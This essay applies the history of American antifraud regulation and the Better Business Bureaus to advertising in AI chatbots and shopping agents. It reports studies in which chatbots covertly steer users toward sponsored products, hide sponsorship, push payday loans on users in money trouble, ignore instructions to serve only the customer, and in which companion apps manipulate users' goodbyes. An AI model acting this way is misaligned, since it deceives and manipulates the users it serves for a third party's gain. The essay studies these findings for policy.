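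The law has always allowed sellers some exaggeration. Puffery, such as "the finest sofa in Chicago", is praise so vague or inflated that the law does not expect a buyer to rely on it. Balleisen finds that Americans have struggled for two centuries to tell puffery from deceit. The distinction matters for AI because a chatbot can praise one product and neglect another without making a false statement.

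### From buyer beware to seller beware, and partly back

Balleisen divides the history of American regulation into four periods. Until the 1880s, the law mostly followed caveat emptor, or "let the buyer beware", under which people were responsible for investigating the firms they dealt with. Business groups, professionals and social reformers increasingly challenged this, and governments set up agencies for particular problems, such as adulterated fertiliser and mail fraud.

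From the 1930s to the 1970s, policy moved towards caveat venditor, or "let the seller beware". Firms had to disclose more, and dissatisfied customers and investors gained more ways to sue. Since the mid-1970s, policymakers who wanted faster growth have relaxed many of these controls. Balleisen thinks this made possible large frauds by some of the world's most important companies. He also suggests that the 2008 financial crisis may have started a fifth, stricter period.

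He concludes that the mid-century rules limited the scale of business fraud. The criminologist Friedrichs (2017) is more pessimistic about the same history, arguing that antifraud campaigns contained fraud somewhat but never fundamentally reduced it. National loss estimates from the 1920s had little factual basis, so the disagreement is hard to settle with figures.

The American Interest's review objects that Balleisen counts the frauds that followed deregulation but not its possible benefits, such as more innovation and competition. This is fair, because a rule can prevent fraud and still cost more than it saves. The review also questions his view that the meaning of fraud depends on its setting, since hardly anyone would defend the dolls' furniture scheme.

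Regulation seems to have worked best where someone could test the product. A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell writes that they can now buy fertiliser and trust that it contains what the label says. The reviewer adds that new products are harder to regulate because honest over-optimism about them can look like deceit. A chatbot's advice is even harder to regulate because it changes with every customer.

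### The companies that policed themselves

Balleisen describes how American businesses funded their own campaign against fraud between 1895 and 1932. Credit managers founded a national association in 1896, partly because swindlers were obtaining goods on credit and disappearing. Advertising executives began setting up "vigilance committees" around 1910. By the 1920s these efforts had produced a network of Better Business Bureaus, non-profits that investigated misleading sellers and warned the public.

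Businesses had several reasons to pay for this. Money lost to a swindler never reached an honest shop or a savings bank. Executives also worried that people who had been cheated would stop trusting advertisements and shares, and in 1919 some feared that the victims would turn to Bolshevism. Businesses also wanted to avoid stricter regulation. Wall Street supported a Bureau in New York partly to prevent the creation of a state agency that could vet share offerings.

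The American Interest asks whether these campaigns were concessions forced on business by farmers' movements that wanted something more radical. Balleisen's own evidence about Wall Street is compatible with that. A company may sincerely adopt a code of conduct and still hope it will prevent legislation.

The Bureaus had some good methods. They sent paid shoppers into stores to check whether the sales staff's claims matched the advertisements. If a shopper found a problem, they usually spoke to the firm privately and publicised the matter only if the firm refused to change. They sent one or two of every hundred justified complaints to prosecutors. In 1928 the Kansas City Bureau reported that it had got 670 inaccurate advertisements changed, far more than a court could have handled. The credit managers' investigators also helped prosecutors win over 80% of the cases that went to trial between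 1925 and mid-1929.

It is less clear that fraud declined. The Bureaus claimed to deter swindlers, but they needed donations, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Even they did not estimate that annual losses fell during the 1920s. When newspapers rejected swindlers' advertisements, the swindlers printed their own financial papers, and promoters exposed in one town moved to another.

The Bureaus also overlooked fraud by the firms that funded them. They warned the public about small promoters, and credit investigators paid particular attention to Syrian and Jewish merchants. But the Bureaus told investors to trust established bankers, some of whom were deceitfully selling very risky foreign bonds. In 1927 an employee of the New York Bureau criticised the high costs of fashionable investment trusts. The next day his manager announced that the views were only the employee's own. In 1930 the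 Bureau appointed Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, to its advisory board. Whitney later went to prison for financial misconduct.

AI companies will probably police outsiders better than themselves. Scammers who use their models damage their reputation and bring in little money, so the companies have good reasons to ban them. The leading companies would find it harder to stop a practice that earned them billions.

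### Does it matter where the advertisement goes?

OpenAI began putting advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized revenue from the ads rose from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, though holiday shopping probably inflated the later figure.

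*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's ad system uses an LLM to work out what a user wants over several messages and then runs an auction among advertisers. OpenAI has promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) suggests that the last promise is the important one. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

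| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

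The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Placing sponsored books first in a chatbot's list had little effect on how often people chose them, but having the chatbot argue for them more than doubled that rate. Only 22.3% of the people who saw those arguments reported noticing any bias. An answer written to promote a product is therefore very different from an advertisement placed beside a neutral answer.

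Salvi and colleagues found that labels did not significantly reduce the share of people choosing sponsored books, but the effect is uncertain. Their figures are compatible with anything from no reduction to a fall of about 12 percentage points, and they recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of people choosing sponsored books.

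The chatbots seldom relied on false claims. They used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books, but made outright false claims only 3 points more often. The tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. A law that requires a false statement of fact would not cover most of these tactics.

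It is less clear whether the participants were worse off. Between 30% and 39% of each group chose to keep their book when offered $1 instead, with no significant difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book.

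However, the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. A real sponsor might pay most to promote whatever has the highest profit margin. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice, but a test of harm would need products that differ in quality or price.

### What do models do when a sponsor only asks?

Salvi's team told the chatbots to persuade people. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 23 models that were encouraged, but not required, to favour certain airlines on an imaginary flight-booking site. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

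Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In another test, the customer had asked to book a particular unsponsored airline. When models suggested a sponsored alternative anyway, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever disclosed it, though it had done comparatively well in the first test, so one test is not enough for a company to judge how a model handles sponsors.

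*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with two older OpenAI models and ten models that anyone can download. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. That figure depends on which LLM classified the replies. When two other LLMs classified the same replies, the rates were 65% and 71%.

In tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of steering by at most 7 points, so the model did not seem to be steering customers simply to make the company more money. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by almost 80 points. Con men also judged how much a mark could pay, but nobody had told this model to do so.

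Being poor protected users less when the sponsor sold loans. Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, which offer small, very expensive loans, and then had a user describe money troubles. The replies mentioned a payday lender or loan in 1,158 of 1,200 trials. The researchers counted mentions by keyword search, which would also include warnings against such loans. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the error below 2%, but 30 is too few to establish that. The rate would still be very high if the error were several times larger.

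Telling the model to serve the customer does not reliably solve the problem. In Maier's tests, this instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. But Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to act only for the customer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may follow such an instruction better.

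Customers did better by giving their own instructions. When users asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the average rate in the ten models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. Despite the paper's title, the table may not explain most of that drop, since just telling the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the rate to 2.4%. Both requests also relied on the model having access to the cheaper flight, so a comparison helps a customer less if the sponsor can decide what appears in it.

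Ordinary tests of a model's ability may not reveal the problem. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of advertising inside chatbot replies, found that instructing a model to serve ads lowered its performance on some tests by only about 2%.

### Agents that buy, and companions that keep talking

An agent that shops for its user does not need to persuade them of anything. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, which compete with Meta's Muse, can make purchases through accounts that users connect. The experiments above predate both products and do not show that either favours sellers who pay.

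But the temptation will probably grow. Websites funded by advertising lose money if an agent reads their pages and leaves out the advertisements. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that websites could share advertising revenue with the agent's provider if the agent shows the advertisements. The provider would then earn money by serving someone other than its user. An agent could also steer a purchase through the questions it asks, which *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines with simulated shoppers. For example, an agent that asks about comfort before price may end up with a list of more expensive products.

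The Better Business Bureaus' shoppers are a useful model for testing AI agents that buy things for users. Stores in the 1920s often paid their sales staff commission, which gave the staff a reason to misdescribe goods. An outside body could ask several AI agents to buy the same item for customers with different incomes and compare the results. Given the Bureaus' record, someone other than the agents' developers should pay for the tests.

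Companion apps that earn more when people stay longer have a conflict of interest even if no sponsor pays them. An outside tester could also check these apps for the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found.

### What does the law require?

Most current rules come from one of two older ideas, disclosure and the duty of loyalty. Disclosure gives the customer information and leaves the choice to him. A duty of loyalty, like the one a trustee owes a beneficiary, requires someone to put another person's interests before his own.

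| Rule | Main requirement | Closest older idea |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Fraud law |
| New York's companion law, from November 2025 | Tell users at the start, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human | Disclosure |
| California's companion law, from January 2026 | Tell users who might be misled that they are talking to an AI; remind known minors to take breaks | Disclosure |
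| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No deceptive or unfair business practices | Fraud law, without proof of intent |
| OpenAI's advertising rules | Label advertisements and keep them out of answers | Disclosure and some loyalty |
| Anthropic's policy | No advertisements in Claude | Loyalty |

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers techniques that distort people's behaviour, even if nobody intended them to. It could therefore apply to a model that learned from users' ratings to manipulate them. But the ban applies only when the harm is significant. Steering someone in debt towards a ruinous loan might meet that requirement, while steering someone towards an overpriced flight might not. The Act's preamble also says that lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself.

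The two state laws go beyond disclosure by requiring companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Their reminders that the app is software do less about manipulation, since most companion app users already know this. An earlier draft of California's law would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using an app, but legislators removed that restriction.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against some of the conduct in these experiments. Wu and colleagues point out that the FTC has treated a supposedly objective ranking as deceptive when companies had secretly paid for their positions. In September 2025, as part of an inquiry that accused no one of wrongdoing, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies make money from users' engagement.

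The FTC's early AI cases mostly concerned exaggerated claims about products, such as DoNotPay's "robot lawyer". The agency's case against Amazon may be a better precedent for companion apps. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. A chatbot that tries to talk users out of leaving when they say goodbye also makes leaving harder, although closing an app is much easier than ending a subscription.

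None of the laws in the table imposes a general duty of loyalty, so users depend largely on companies' promises. Those promises have some legal force in the United States, because the FTC can treat breaking a public promise as deception. But a company can usually change its policy going forward. The Bureaus' history is a reason to doubt that voluntary rules will survive when they threaten a major source of income.

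Salvi's results support separating advice from advertising rather than labelling a mixture of the two. But they come from only one experiment with cheap books, and it did not test whether a company would maintain the separation for years.

### The case for leaving it alone

Persuasion is lawful, and much of it is useful. A good bookseller also recommends some books more warmly than others. Salvi's participants liked the chatbots better than the search page, and those who were persuaded valued their books about as much as the others did. Advertising also helps OpenAI offer a free version of ChatGPT to people who would not pay for it, as the company argues in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Anthropic can more easily keep to its decision to avoid advertising if enough customers pay.

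A vague ban on manipulation could lead regulators to treat sympathy as a sales technique, and cautious companies would then make their chatbots colder to everyone, including lonely people who benefit from a kind reply. It could also favor large companies, which can afford lawyers to argue about the meaning of "manipulative", while a small competitor may withdraw its product. Critics of the Better Business Bureaus similarly complained that antifraud campaigns protected established firms from new rivals.

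These are good arguments against broad rules but weaker ones against narrow rules. A regulator can prohibit secret payments for recommendations, or require an AI companion to accept a user's first goodbye, without defining manipulation. Paid shoppers could test the second rule directly. To check the first, they would also need access to a company's contracts and instructions, because a biased recommendation can look like an honest one. Neither rule would address a chatbot that flatters people simply because they like being flattered.
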